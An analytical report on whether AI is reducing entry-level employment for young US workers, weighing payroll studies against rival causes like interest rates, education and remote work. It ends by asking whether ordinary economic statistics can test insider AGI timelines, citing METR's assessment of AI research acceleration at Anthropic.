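The fifth fact is that young workers' employment grew less in occupations where people used AI more to automate work. When automation use was one standard deviation above average, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, about 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, and less than 2 points lower for older workers. Using AI to complement work had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, and workers in their forties did slightly better where it was common. The decline among exposed young workers was also sharpest, at about 19 percent, in the states where people use Claude most, though those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

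Employers changed how many young workers they employed but largely left base pay alone. Starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relationship with exposure to AI. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which are largest in the well-paid jobs that AI can affect most, so some pay cuts could be missing from the data.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as facts about employment and do not claim to measure AI's effect, partly because the gap shrinks when they account for education and is much smaller in national surveys. News coverage has been less careful. The summary of Lichtenberg's *'It's not going away'* (2026) describes their finding as "AI is eating entry-level work".

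### How 11 and 10 percent become 19

The kept-pace shortfall compares two growth factors. Employment in the more exposed occupations is now 0.89 times its level in November 2022, and in the less exposed occupations it is 1.10 times, so

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in November 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if their number had grown as fast as that of young workers in less exposed jobs. Of the 21 missing jobs, 11 existed in 2022 and have since disappeared, and 10 are growth that didn't happen. The missing growth might be just as harmful to a graduate looking for work, but it is much more hypothetical. If care homes hired more young people for reasons unrelated to AI, and the less exposed group grew by 20 percent instead of 10, the shortfall would rise to 26 percent without any change in exposed jobs.

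Young people who switch to less exposed work also count twice in the comparison, since they shrink one group and enlarge the other. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations there were about 75 in less exposed ones, and that number has grown to roughly 83. At the extreme, all of that growth could be people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. Without switching, the exposed group would then have about 97 workers and the other group still 75, a shortfall of only 3 or 4 percent. How many people switched is unknown, but total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9 percent.

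Earlier versions of the paper gave different headline figures because they used a different method. The August 2025 version reported a decline of 13 percent, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), the November version, reported 16 percent. Both used regressions that compared exposure groups within the same firm in the same month. If a struggling retailer stops hiring for every job, this method attributes the decline to the firm and not to exposure. The economists now prefer the simple ratio because it requires no modeling choices. The ratio already gave 15 percent in July 2025, when the regression gave 13, so reading the sequence 13, 16, 19 as a trend exaggerates how fast the gap has grown.

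The change of method also matters because the regression results have weakened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing titles. With the original sample rules, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth of occupations is now about 5 percent, down from 11 percent in the August 2025 release, and is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up, at about 12 percent. Looser sample rules give statistically significant declines of about 7 and 11 percent, respectively. The simple ratio is easier to check, but it can't rule out that young people in exposed occupations happened to work for firms that were struggling for other reasons.

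### What the newest data show

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the main series every month on its Canaries Dashboard. The October 21 update compares growth over the past year with the average since ChatGPT's release, but it does not give a new kept-pace shortfall.

| Yearly change in employment, ages 22–25 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth, average since November 2022 | −4.5% | −2.5% |
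| Most exposed fifth, past year | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Least exposed fifth, average since November 2022 | +1.3% | +2.7% |
| Least exposed fifth, past year | −3.6% | +1.1% |

Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen slightly faster over the past year than before. But their employment in the least exposed occupations has weakened even more, so the gap between the two has widened more slowly. Among women, the gap grew by 1.8 points over the past year, compared with an average of 5.8 points a year since 2022. The least exposed fifth of occupations contains only about 6 percent of the sample's workers, so its growth rate is probably volatile.

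The headline series shows a similar slowdown. The shortfall reached 15 percent in the 32 months to July 2025, or nearly half a point a month. It then grew by 4 points over the next 11 months, or just over a third of a point a month. Rounding makes the second rate imprecise, but there is no sign of acceleration in a year when AI improved rapidly and many more firms adopted it. That is puzzling if AI caused the whole gap, unless firms are slow to change their hiring plans.

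### How far this is from half of entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs runs out at the end of May 2030, 47 months after the latest payroll figures in the paper. If the shortfall keeps growing at the pace of the past 11 months, it will then be

19 + (4 ÷ 11) × 47 ≈ 36 percent

That would be a severe setback for a generation of office workers, but well short of half. The extrapolation is meant only for comparison. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they don't know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilize or reverse.

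How much faster the decline would have to become depends on what "half" means and on the starting date.

| Meaning of "half" | Reached so far | Recent pace | Pace needed until May 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% shortfall against peers since November 2022 | 19% | 4.4 points a year | 7.9 points a year |
| 50% shortfall against peers since July 2025 | 5% | 5.1 points a year | 11.6 points a year |
| Half as many jobs as in 2025 | 3–5% | 3–5 points a year | 11–12 points a year |

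The first row favors Amodei because most of the gap it includes opened before he spoke. The Stanford lab also thinks that causes other than AI probably explain the declines before 2024. Counting from July 2025 is closer to what he predicted and gives a shortfall of about 5 percent (0.81 ÷ 0.85). The last row uses the dashboard's figures for men and women in the most exposed fifth of occupations, without a comparison group. To match his prediction, the decline has to be about two to four times as fast as it has been, depending on the row.

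The shortfall since 2022 could reach 50 percent by the deadline without a sudden jump, if the amount it widens each year grew by about a quarter annually. Starting from July 2025, that amount would have to grow by more than a third annually. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 or 2028 could easily find either rate plausible, but the acceleration has not yet begun. The gap is smaller in national surveys, so the country as a whole is probably further from these thresholds than ADP's clients are.

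Hiring rates should give an earlier warning than headcounts. The 22-to-25 age group spans only four years, so about a quarter of its workers age out every year and employers have to keep hiring to maintain its size. For the group to be half its normal size in May 2030 without large layoffs, the number of young people starting exposed jobs would have to average about half its normal level over the preceding four years, a period that has already begun. If hiring is still near its current level at the end of 2028, hiring cuts alone could hardly shrink the group that much by May 2030, and firms would have to dismiss large numbers of young staff.

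### Unemployment, overall and among graduates

Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The rate fell even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people that month. The labor force has shrunk by a million over the past year. *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (CBS News, 2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. The unemployment rate is far below the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei also predicted.

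A low national unemployment rate is weak evidence that young workers are doing well, because there are too few of them to change it much. About 14.7 million Americans aged 20 to 24 have jobs. If that number had fallen by 1.9 percent, as employment of young workers did in the ADP sample, and everyone affected was still looking for work, about 280,000 more people would be unemployed. That would add less than 0.2 points to the national unemployment rate but about 1.8 points to the rate for 20- to 24-year-olds.

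The unemployment rate for that age group was 7.5 percent in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It had been 7.1 percent in August and 8.0 percent in September, so it would take several months to distinguish a 1.8-point effect from noise. The figure also combines graduates with people who left school at 18, and programmers with waiters. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over was 2.6 percent, but most of them got their first jobs long ago.

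The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* covers a more relevant group, graduates aged 22 to 27. Their unemployment rate fell to 5.2 percent in the latest update, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a report by the local news site FingerLakes1. That is about a percentage point above the national rate, but it has been falling while the ADP gap widened.

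Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. They found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed, such as those who had stopped looking, raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

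The graduate figures and the payroll records can both be right if graduates who can't get exposed jobs take less exposed ones. Those whose new employers use ADP also add to the growth of the less exposed group. The best official sign of this would be a rise in underemployment, the share of employed recent graduates whose jobs don't normally require a degree. It was 42.5 percent in the latest update, but it has been around 40 percent or higher for decades, so only a clear and lasting rise would suggest something new.

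| Series | Latest figure | If firms stop hiring beginners for exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, all ages | 4.0% | Barely moves, and can fall if young people stop looking |
| Unemployment, graduates aged 25 and over | 2.6% | Barely moves at first |
| Unemployment, ages 20–24 | 7.5% | Rises, unless they find other work or stay in education |
| Unemployment, recent graduates | 5.2% | Rises more, with the same exceptions |
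| Recent graduates in jobs that need no degree | 42.5% | Rises if they take other work |
| Employment in exposed jobs, ages 22–25 (ADP) | 11% below November 2022 | Falls within months |

Job counts by industry can hide the effect too. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting firms, have added 269,000 jobs since October 2025. That number would be the same whether employers hired new graduates or people with ten years' experience.

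## Whether AI caused the decline in entry-level hiring

Occupations with high AI exposure pay better than others, employ more graduates and are easier to do from home. Anything else that hurt young office workers after 2022 would therefore look much like an effect of AI. To test several such causes, Brynjolfsson and colleagues first compare employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds across occupations between November 2022 and June 2026. Growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. They then repeat the comparison while holding another characteristic constant, for example by comparing exposed and unexposed jobs with similar shares of graduates. If the gap shrinks, that characteristic may explain part of it.

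| Held constant | Gap in growth, ages 22–25 | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Only education makes much difference, but each test is only as good as its measure of the rival cause.

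### Higher interest rates and weak hiring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, so firms hire less. In the Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that hiring slowed more than six months before AI could plausibly have affected it. They say employment began to fall in November 2022 because firms were already hiring fewer people than were leaving.

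They add that a hiring slowdown shrinks the youngest age group most. For example, a profession might have 100 workers aged 22 to 25, all of whom started at 22, after university. Each year 25 of them turn 26 and 25 beginners replace them. If firms cut hiring by 40 percent, 15 beginners arrive and the group has 90 workers after a year. Another job might also have 100 workers aged 22 to 25, but many of them started at 18. Of its 25 yearly replacements, 15 are existing staff who turn 22 and 10 are new hires. The same cut reduces the new hires to 6, which leaves 21 replacements and 96 workers. The profession's group is now about 6 percent smaller than the other job's (1 − 90 ÷ 96), although employers in both cut hiring equally and AI played no part.

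Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds. In both cases, exposed and unexposed jobs differ less in how much they depend on new hires, so this arithmetic can't explain the whole gap.

*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 note by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, examines interest rates as another possible explanation for the decline. Jobs exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very rate-sensitive but has little exposure to AI. When the economists split occupations into more and less rate-sensitive halves, exposed young workers fell behind in both. However, the sensitivity scores come from changes in monetary policy before 2020, mainly reflect industries that produce goods, and do not distinguish between young and old workers. The scores could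 easily miss a software start-up that stopped hiring when investors' money became scarce.

Government records allow a better test. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, tracked the employment of 22- to 24-year-olds by industry and state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, their employment fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Highly exposed industries were not unusually sensitive to monetary policy, but Tucker estimates that monetary policy could still account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment by mid-2025. Interest rates also don't explain well why the gap kept growing after rates peaked, though long-term rates have risen again in 2026.

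Weak hiring has hurt young people generally. The employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, with no comparable fall among people aged 25 to 64, according to St. Louis Fed research reported by CIO Dive. A general slowdown probably explains much of young people's difficulty finding work, but not why those in occupations exposed to AI have done so much worse than the rest.

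### The end of the technology boom

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A 2022 change in tax law also stopped them from deducting the full cost of software development immediately. Both might have hurt young programmers even without AI. But the gap is almost the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms. Technology employment has also fallen only 0.7 percent since 2023, according to *Class of 2026* (2026) by EPI, a Washington think tank, and only about a tenth of young graduates work in the sector.

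Even among programmers, the industry's troubles don't seem to be the main cause. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) used the official household survey to study occupations that involve a lot of programming. Employment growth in these occupations slowed sharply after ChatGPT's release, and the slowdown remained after they accounted for the industries in which coders work, so something seems to have affected the occupation itself. AI is the obvious candidate, but programming is also easy to do from home or from another country, which could explain some of the slowdown.

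### Education

The gap roughly halves when the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, and its 95 percent range then includes zero. Recent graduates may be less well prepared because the pandemic disrupted their education. Young graduates' job-finding rates have also been declining since 2000, according to Cleveland Fed research that Nemecek cites.

But holding education constant may also remove part of AI's effect. AI may be one reason graduate occupations are hiring fewer beginners, since it can replace much of the codified knowledge that universities teach. If AI affected all graduate jobs equally and no others, comparing jobs with the same share of graduates would show no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 18 and 9 points as the ends of a range.

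Their data also show that a weak market for graduates can't fully explain the decline. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers are graduates, employment of young workers has fallen whether or not the work is highly exposed to AI. But where fewer than 30 percent are graduates, it has fallen in the most exposed jobs and risen in the least exposed.

*The job market for young people is brutal. Is AI to blame?* describes work by Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag, who found that young people without degrees have done even worse than graduates since 2023. They counted everyone of working age up to 25 except full-time students. Goldschlag said the result "makes me doubt that this is an AI story". It raises the same doubt about any explanation that blames a problem specific to graduates.

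### Remote work and outsourcing

Remote work makes it harder for beginners to learn by watching colleagues and asking them questions. It also makes beginners harder to supervise, so a firm that has gone remote may prefer to hire people who already know the job. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, September 2026) makes the best case for remote work as an explanation of the decline. It uses 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In all four countries, the share of new hires going to junior workers has fallen sharply since late 2022, to about 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level.

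Taken separately, AI exposure and remote work predict the decline about equally well. When the two economists include both, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that junior hiring later fell more at employers that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022.

The two explanations are hard to separate because they apply to mostly the same jobs. Across occupations, the rank correlation between AI exposure and remote work is 0.77. Treating that as an ordinary correlation, only about

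1 − 0.77² ≈ 0.41

or 41 percent of the variation in AI exposure is independent of remote work. In such a contest, the factor that researchers measure more accurately tends to win. The remote-work measure reflects what employers offered in their advertisements, whereas the AI measure is an estimate of which tasks a language model could speed up. Lambert and Schindler considered this problem and ran simulations, which suggested that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result.

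Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same remote-work measure to payroll data, and the gap fell only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also found that exposed young workers fell behind in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. This is evidence against outsourcing as well, since an employer can't move a receptionist's job to another country. The two studies probably disagree because of their data. Lambert and Schindler used online résumés, mostly from LinkedIn, and identified juniors largely by job title, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and age.

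Timing is also a problem for the remote-work explanation, because offices emptied in 2020 but the sharp fall in junior hiring began more than two years later. Lambert and Schindler think firms needed time to reorganize. They also cite an estimate by Natalia Emanuel and co-authors that remote work explains 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since 2019, a rise that began before generative AI spread.

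### When the decline began

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was already changing relative to other occupations before ChatGPT. By mid-2020, employment in the most exposed fifth had gained about 13 points on the least exposed fifth compared with 2018–19, probably because office workers kept their jobs when restaurants and shops closed. It has since lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed fifth. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic gain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this reversal was complete by November 2022, so it doesn't explain the remaining 17 points.

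AI may not explain the start of that second decline, even though the timing matches. Tucker finds that firms in exposed industries cut hiring of young workers immediately after ChatGPT's release. But in September 2023 fewer than 4 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, so it is hard to see how AI could have replaced many beginners by then.

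In their February note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposure groups within the same firm and find that the decline becomes significant only in 2024. They therefore attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. A start in 2024 is much easier to reconcile with the spread of AI than an earlier one, but their within-firm estimates have since weakened, so this date is also uncertain.

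### Comparing firms instead of occupations

If AI is the cause, firms that use it should have cut junior hiring more than firms that don't. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, updated May 2026) tested this with the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. It counted a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025.

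Junior employment moved in parallel at AI adopters and other firms from 2015 until the first quarter of 2023, when it began to fall at adopters. After six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors. Senior employment showed no such break. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm also gave a decline of about 9 percent, which rules out general trouble at adopting firms as the cause. Junior employment at these firms also did not respond unusually to changes in monetary policy.

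Remote work is harder to rule out, because it could hurt juniors and spare seniors in the same firm. Other research also suggests that firms with remote staff were more likely to go on to adopt AI. In addition, the decline started earlier than would be expected if AI had caused it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to take over the work, and note that the decline could be temporary if those firms expected too much too soon.

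*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 highly exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces, to government records of jobs and pay. It found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not reduced early-career employment any more than workplaces that didn't, even when they also provided chatbots and training. The study also rules out average effects of chatbot use on workers' earnings or hours larger than 2 percent.

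This is good evidence that ordinary chatbot use had not replaced beginners in Denmark by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence about AI in general. The records end before much of the recent progress, and even at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had used them on the job. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters also made a much larger commitment, hiring someone to rebuild operations around AI rather than just encouraging people to use a chatbot.

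Adopters in the American study account for only about 16 percent of employment. If they employed the same share of juniors, and other firms were unaffected, a 9 percent decline would remove

0.16 × 0.09 ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percent of all junior jobs. That is far too little to produce a 19 percent shortfall in exposed occupations. Either AI explains only a small part of the shortfall, or firms that never advertised for AI specialists have cut junior hiring too. Comparing firms can't settle which. If every employer hires fewer juniors because it expects AI to improve, adopters and non-adopters will look the same.

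### Why the results differ

| Study | Junior workers | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22–25 | Occupations, US payrolls | 19% shortfall by June 2026 |
| Tucker | Ages 22–24 | Industries within states, US government records | Employment down 12% in ten quarters |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Junior positions | Firms, US résumés | Employment down 9% in six quarters |
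| Lambert and Schindler | Junior positions | Occupations and firms, résumés in four countries | Little AI effect after accounting for remote work |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Early-career workers | Workplaces, Danish government records | No difference by December 2024 |

Studies of the whole labor market mostly find that AI has had very little effect. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale describe the mix of occupations as broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A later Yale analysis found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data also show no large-scale job losses in occupations exposed to AI, and they cite Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan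 Goldschlag's 2025 paper *AI and Jobs* as further evidence.

These findings are compatible with a large effect on beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP payroll sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. Even if they made up a full 10 percent, an 11 percent fall in their employment in those occupations would come to only

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.006

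or 0.6 percent of all jobs, which would hardly change the national mix of occupations.

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, found that unemployment had not risen systematically in the occupations most exposed to AI, but that hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into them had slowed. Their measure of exposure combines what a language model could do with what people use Claude for, and it gives more weight to automation. Hisokawa (2026), in *Anthropic Study Finds No AI Job Losses Yet*, puts the slowdown at 14 percent, and TechInformed calls the evidence for it tentative. Both economists work for Anthropic, though its chief executive's warnings would lead one to expect an effect on unemployment.

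The same method gives different results with different data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew to 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The survey's 95 percent range, from −5.5 to +1.1, includes zero. But in professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. The overall difference comes mainly from education, health care and public administration, where young people's employment in exposed jobs did much better in the survey than in ADP's records. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the difference.

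The agreement in business services matters more for Amodei's forecast, which is about finance, consulting and law. The national figure may be smaller because hospitals, schools and government offices have hired young people who would otherwise have worked in those industries. That would reduce the harm to graduates, but entry-level jobs in the industries he named would still be disappearing.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

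Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That averages about 5,000 a month, and the total equals roughly one American worker in 800. Sarah Dong, the Goldman strategist who published the count, wrote that AI's effect on jobs had become "increasingly visible in recent months", but the October figure was only 1,200. Faisal (2026) notes in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that the bank has not shown how it counts these layoffs.

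*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) weighs the layoffs against 319,000 new construction jobs building data centers. The national total may show a net gain, but few laid-off graphic designers can work as electricians, and many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. A firm that hired too many people or lost customers looks better if it attributes layoffs to efficiency gains from AI, which critics call "AI washing". *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reports that investors have been punishing companies that announce layoffs, which gives managers more reason to look for a flattering explanation. But blaming AI can anger employees and customers, so some firms may prefer not to mention it. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs in a few months during a major push into AI and said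 that it was reducing bureaucracy (Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*). Outsiders cannot tell whether AI or the effort to reduce bureaucracy contributed more to the cuts.

A recession would make companies' explanations even less reliable. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that firms have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Managers could then blame weak demand for cutting jobs they had planned to automate anyway, or blame AI for cuts they would have made in any recession.

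The count of layoffs that companies attribute to AI would be a poor measure of how beginners have fared even if every company told the truth, because beginners have lost out mainly through reduced hiring, which companies rarely announce. Unemployment insurance claims are a better source on layoffs than company statements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of California claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in occupations exposed to AI, so AI may be starting to affect people who already have jobs.

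### What a convincing test would need

None of these studies assigned AI to firms at random. The cleanest test would be an experiment in which an AI company offered its best agents free to a random half of the firms that applied for them, and researchers then compared junior hiring in the two halves. Suppose that a typical firm's junior headcount changes by 40 percent from year to year for unrelated reasons (one standard deviation), and that researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent effect. Each half would need about

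2 × (2.8 × 40 ÷ 5)² ≈ 1,000 firms

A large AI company could run this experiment, though the firms left out would have to go without similar tools for a year or more. The experiment would also miss any effects that come through competitors or expectations about future AI. To measure those, researchers would have to offer the agents to whole regions or industries at different times.

Better employment records would help even without an experiment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would frequently record the age and occupation of every worker in the country. Researchers could then compare occupations as AI improves at some kinds of work before others. If a new model suddenly became good at bookkeeping but no better at paralegal work, and firms then hired fewer junior bookkeepers while paralegal hiring did not fall, remote work and interest rates would be unlikely explanations.

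AI has probably caused part of the decline, but nobody has yet shown how much. The best evidence is that young workers have fared worst in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, a pattern that education, remote work and interest rates don't obviously predict. Controlling for all three reduces the gap from 18 points to 8. The remaining gap may understate AI's effect, because AI could act partly through education, or overstate it, because other causes remain. The evidence fits reasonably well with AI having caused somewhat under half of the shortfall, mostly since 2024, but doesn't rule out that AI caused nearly all of it or none.

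## Whether missing signals would count against insider timelines

Skeptics often argue that if AI were about to match skilled people, the economy would show it. The argument has four premises:

1. By a given year, AI can do most junior cognitive work.
2. Firms adopt it within a few years.
3. Adoption replaces workers or raises output.
4. Official statistics register the change.

If the figures stay ordinary, at least one of the four premises is false. But only the first is about what AI can do, so an insider whose date has passed without visible effects can still say the date was right by rejecting any of the other three. Ordinary figures therefore count against the date only if there are good reasons to believe the premises about adoption, its effects and measurement.

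### Whether AI can do the work and firms will use it

AI can do well on tests and still be unable to do a junior's job. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly improving at skills relevant to AI research, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. But a system with those skills can't necessarily do the job of a trainee consultant, who may have to work out why a client is unhappy. In Asterisk's 2025 dialogue *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, asked how well training on easily collected data, such as games and simulations, carries over to messier tasks like booking flights or making money. She noted that good tests of this are hard to build.

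If AI ability carries over badly to a trainee's messier work, productivity and entry-level employment statistics should look ordinary. But a system that can't do that work isn't AGI by Hassabis's definition or the AI Futures Project's, so their dates would be wrong. An insider timeline could still be right only if it used a definition of AGI as loose as Brockman's.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called diffusion "cope", an excuse for what AI models can't do. Like Aschenbrenner, he thinks firms would quickly adopt an AI that could do the work. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei replied that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast, and that Anthropic still has to do a lot of selling. That could reasonably explain a delay of a few years, but not a decade of ordinary productivity and employment figures.

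Laws and company policies could delay adoption much longer than reluctant customers would. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an August 2026 interview that the leading laboratories were not releasing their best models, and he also mentioned state restrictions on data centers (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*). In September, Amodei urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

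If the most capable systems never reach customers, the statistics can't test what those systems could do. But outsiders can usually find out whether a company has released a model, so insiders can't use this explanation whenever it suits them. Patel imagines a laboratory keeping its best model six months ahead of what customers can buy, which would only move a test from the end of 2028 to mid-2029. It would take a ban or a pause of a year or more to make the test useless. Even then, Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs would have failed, because he predicted what would happen to those jobs, not just what AI would be able to do.

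### Whether adoption must change jobs or output

Demand for work may grow as the work gets cheaper, as in the Jevons paradox that Amodei invoked, and this could explain why jobs have survived. But output per hour would still rise, so growing demand can't also explain flat productivity.

Productivity and entry-level employment could both stay flat if AI speeds up only part of a job. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if programming takes half of people's time and the other half is a strict bottleneck, no speed-up in programming can more than double overall speed. AI that can do the whole job removes this limit, so the bottleneck is a better explanation for flat figures today than it would be after AGI.

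Firms may also use AI to compete for the same money. Patel says the trading firm Jane Street is one of Anthropic's biggest customers and gains far more from AI than it pays. Some of those gains presumably come from other traders, so the firm's profits can rise with little effect on national output. Similarly, opposing lawyers in a case could each file twice as many documents. But most junior office work doesn't involve this kind of competition.

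SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* raises the remaining objection, that AI's output will be real before anyone can measure it, because GDP counts what firms spend on AI but misses what the AI produces unless somebody sells it at a visible price. It quotes Kevin Warsh, then about to become chairman of the Federal Reserve, who warned in December 2025 that anyone relying on the data would be "late". Mismeasurement and the J-curve could hide a point or two of annual growth, but not 10 or 15 points, and neither can explain why jobs haven't disappeared.

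Growing demand would explain why entry-level jobs haven't disappeared, and mismeasurement would explain why productivity growth hasn't risen, but an insider who relies on these explanations needs both. Slow adoption would explain both results, which makes it the insiders' best defense. Their strongest version of that argument starts with what happens inside the laboratories.

### AI research first, the economy later

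On the research-first view, AI will speed up AI research before it changes much else. Laboratories already know how to use their own models, can score many experiments automatically and don't have to persuade a customer or a regulator. As the models improve, the laboratories shift computing power from paying users to research. Most of the progress toward AGI then happens inside a few companies, and the wider economy gets the results late.

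Patel thinks this shift has begun. He estimates that laboratories use about 60 percent of their computing power for research and training and 40 percent to serve users. He expects the users' share to shrink, though most people expect it to grow. Anthropic has earned up to $50 million a year from each megawatt of computing power that costs it $10 to $15 million, but Patel argues that the companies' leaders think building AGI will be worth far more.

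National accounts would show very little of a jump in researchers' productivity. Statisticians generally value the research a company does for itself by what it costs, since nobody sells it. If 10,000 researchers with the same pay and computers got ten times as much done, measured output wouldn't change. Employment wouldn't change either, because 10,000 people are less than 0.01% of American workers.

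Before the current boom, Daniel Kokotajlo objected in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* to the common habit of defining transformative AI by its effect on world growth. In his view, the point that matters is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thought this was reasonably likely to happen before growth noticeably sped up, though he called his arguments inconclusive. If he is right, GDP would be a poor warning system even if it eventually confirmed the insiders' forecasts.

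### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence for the research-first view is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

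METR's main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic researchers described "signs of life".

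The American economy looked ordinary during the same year, with labor productivity growing 2.4 percent and unemployment staying close to 4 percent, while AI research at a leading laboratory apparently doubled in speed. Anyone who took those economic figures as evidence against an acceleration would have been wrong.

However, outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. The public estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Benchmark scores are close to the maximum, and METR is unsure how far the results apply to messier work.

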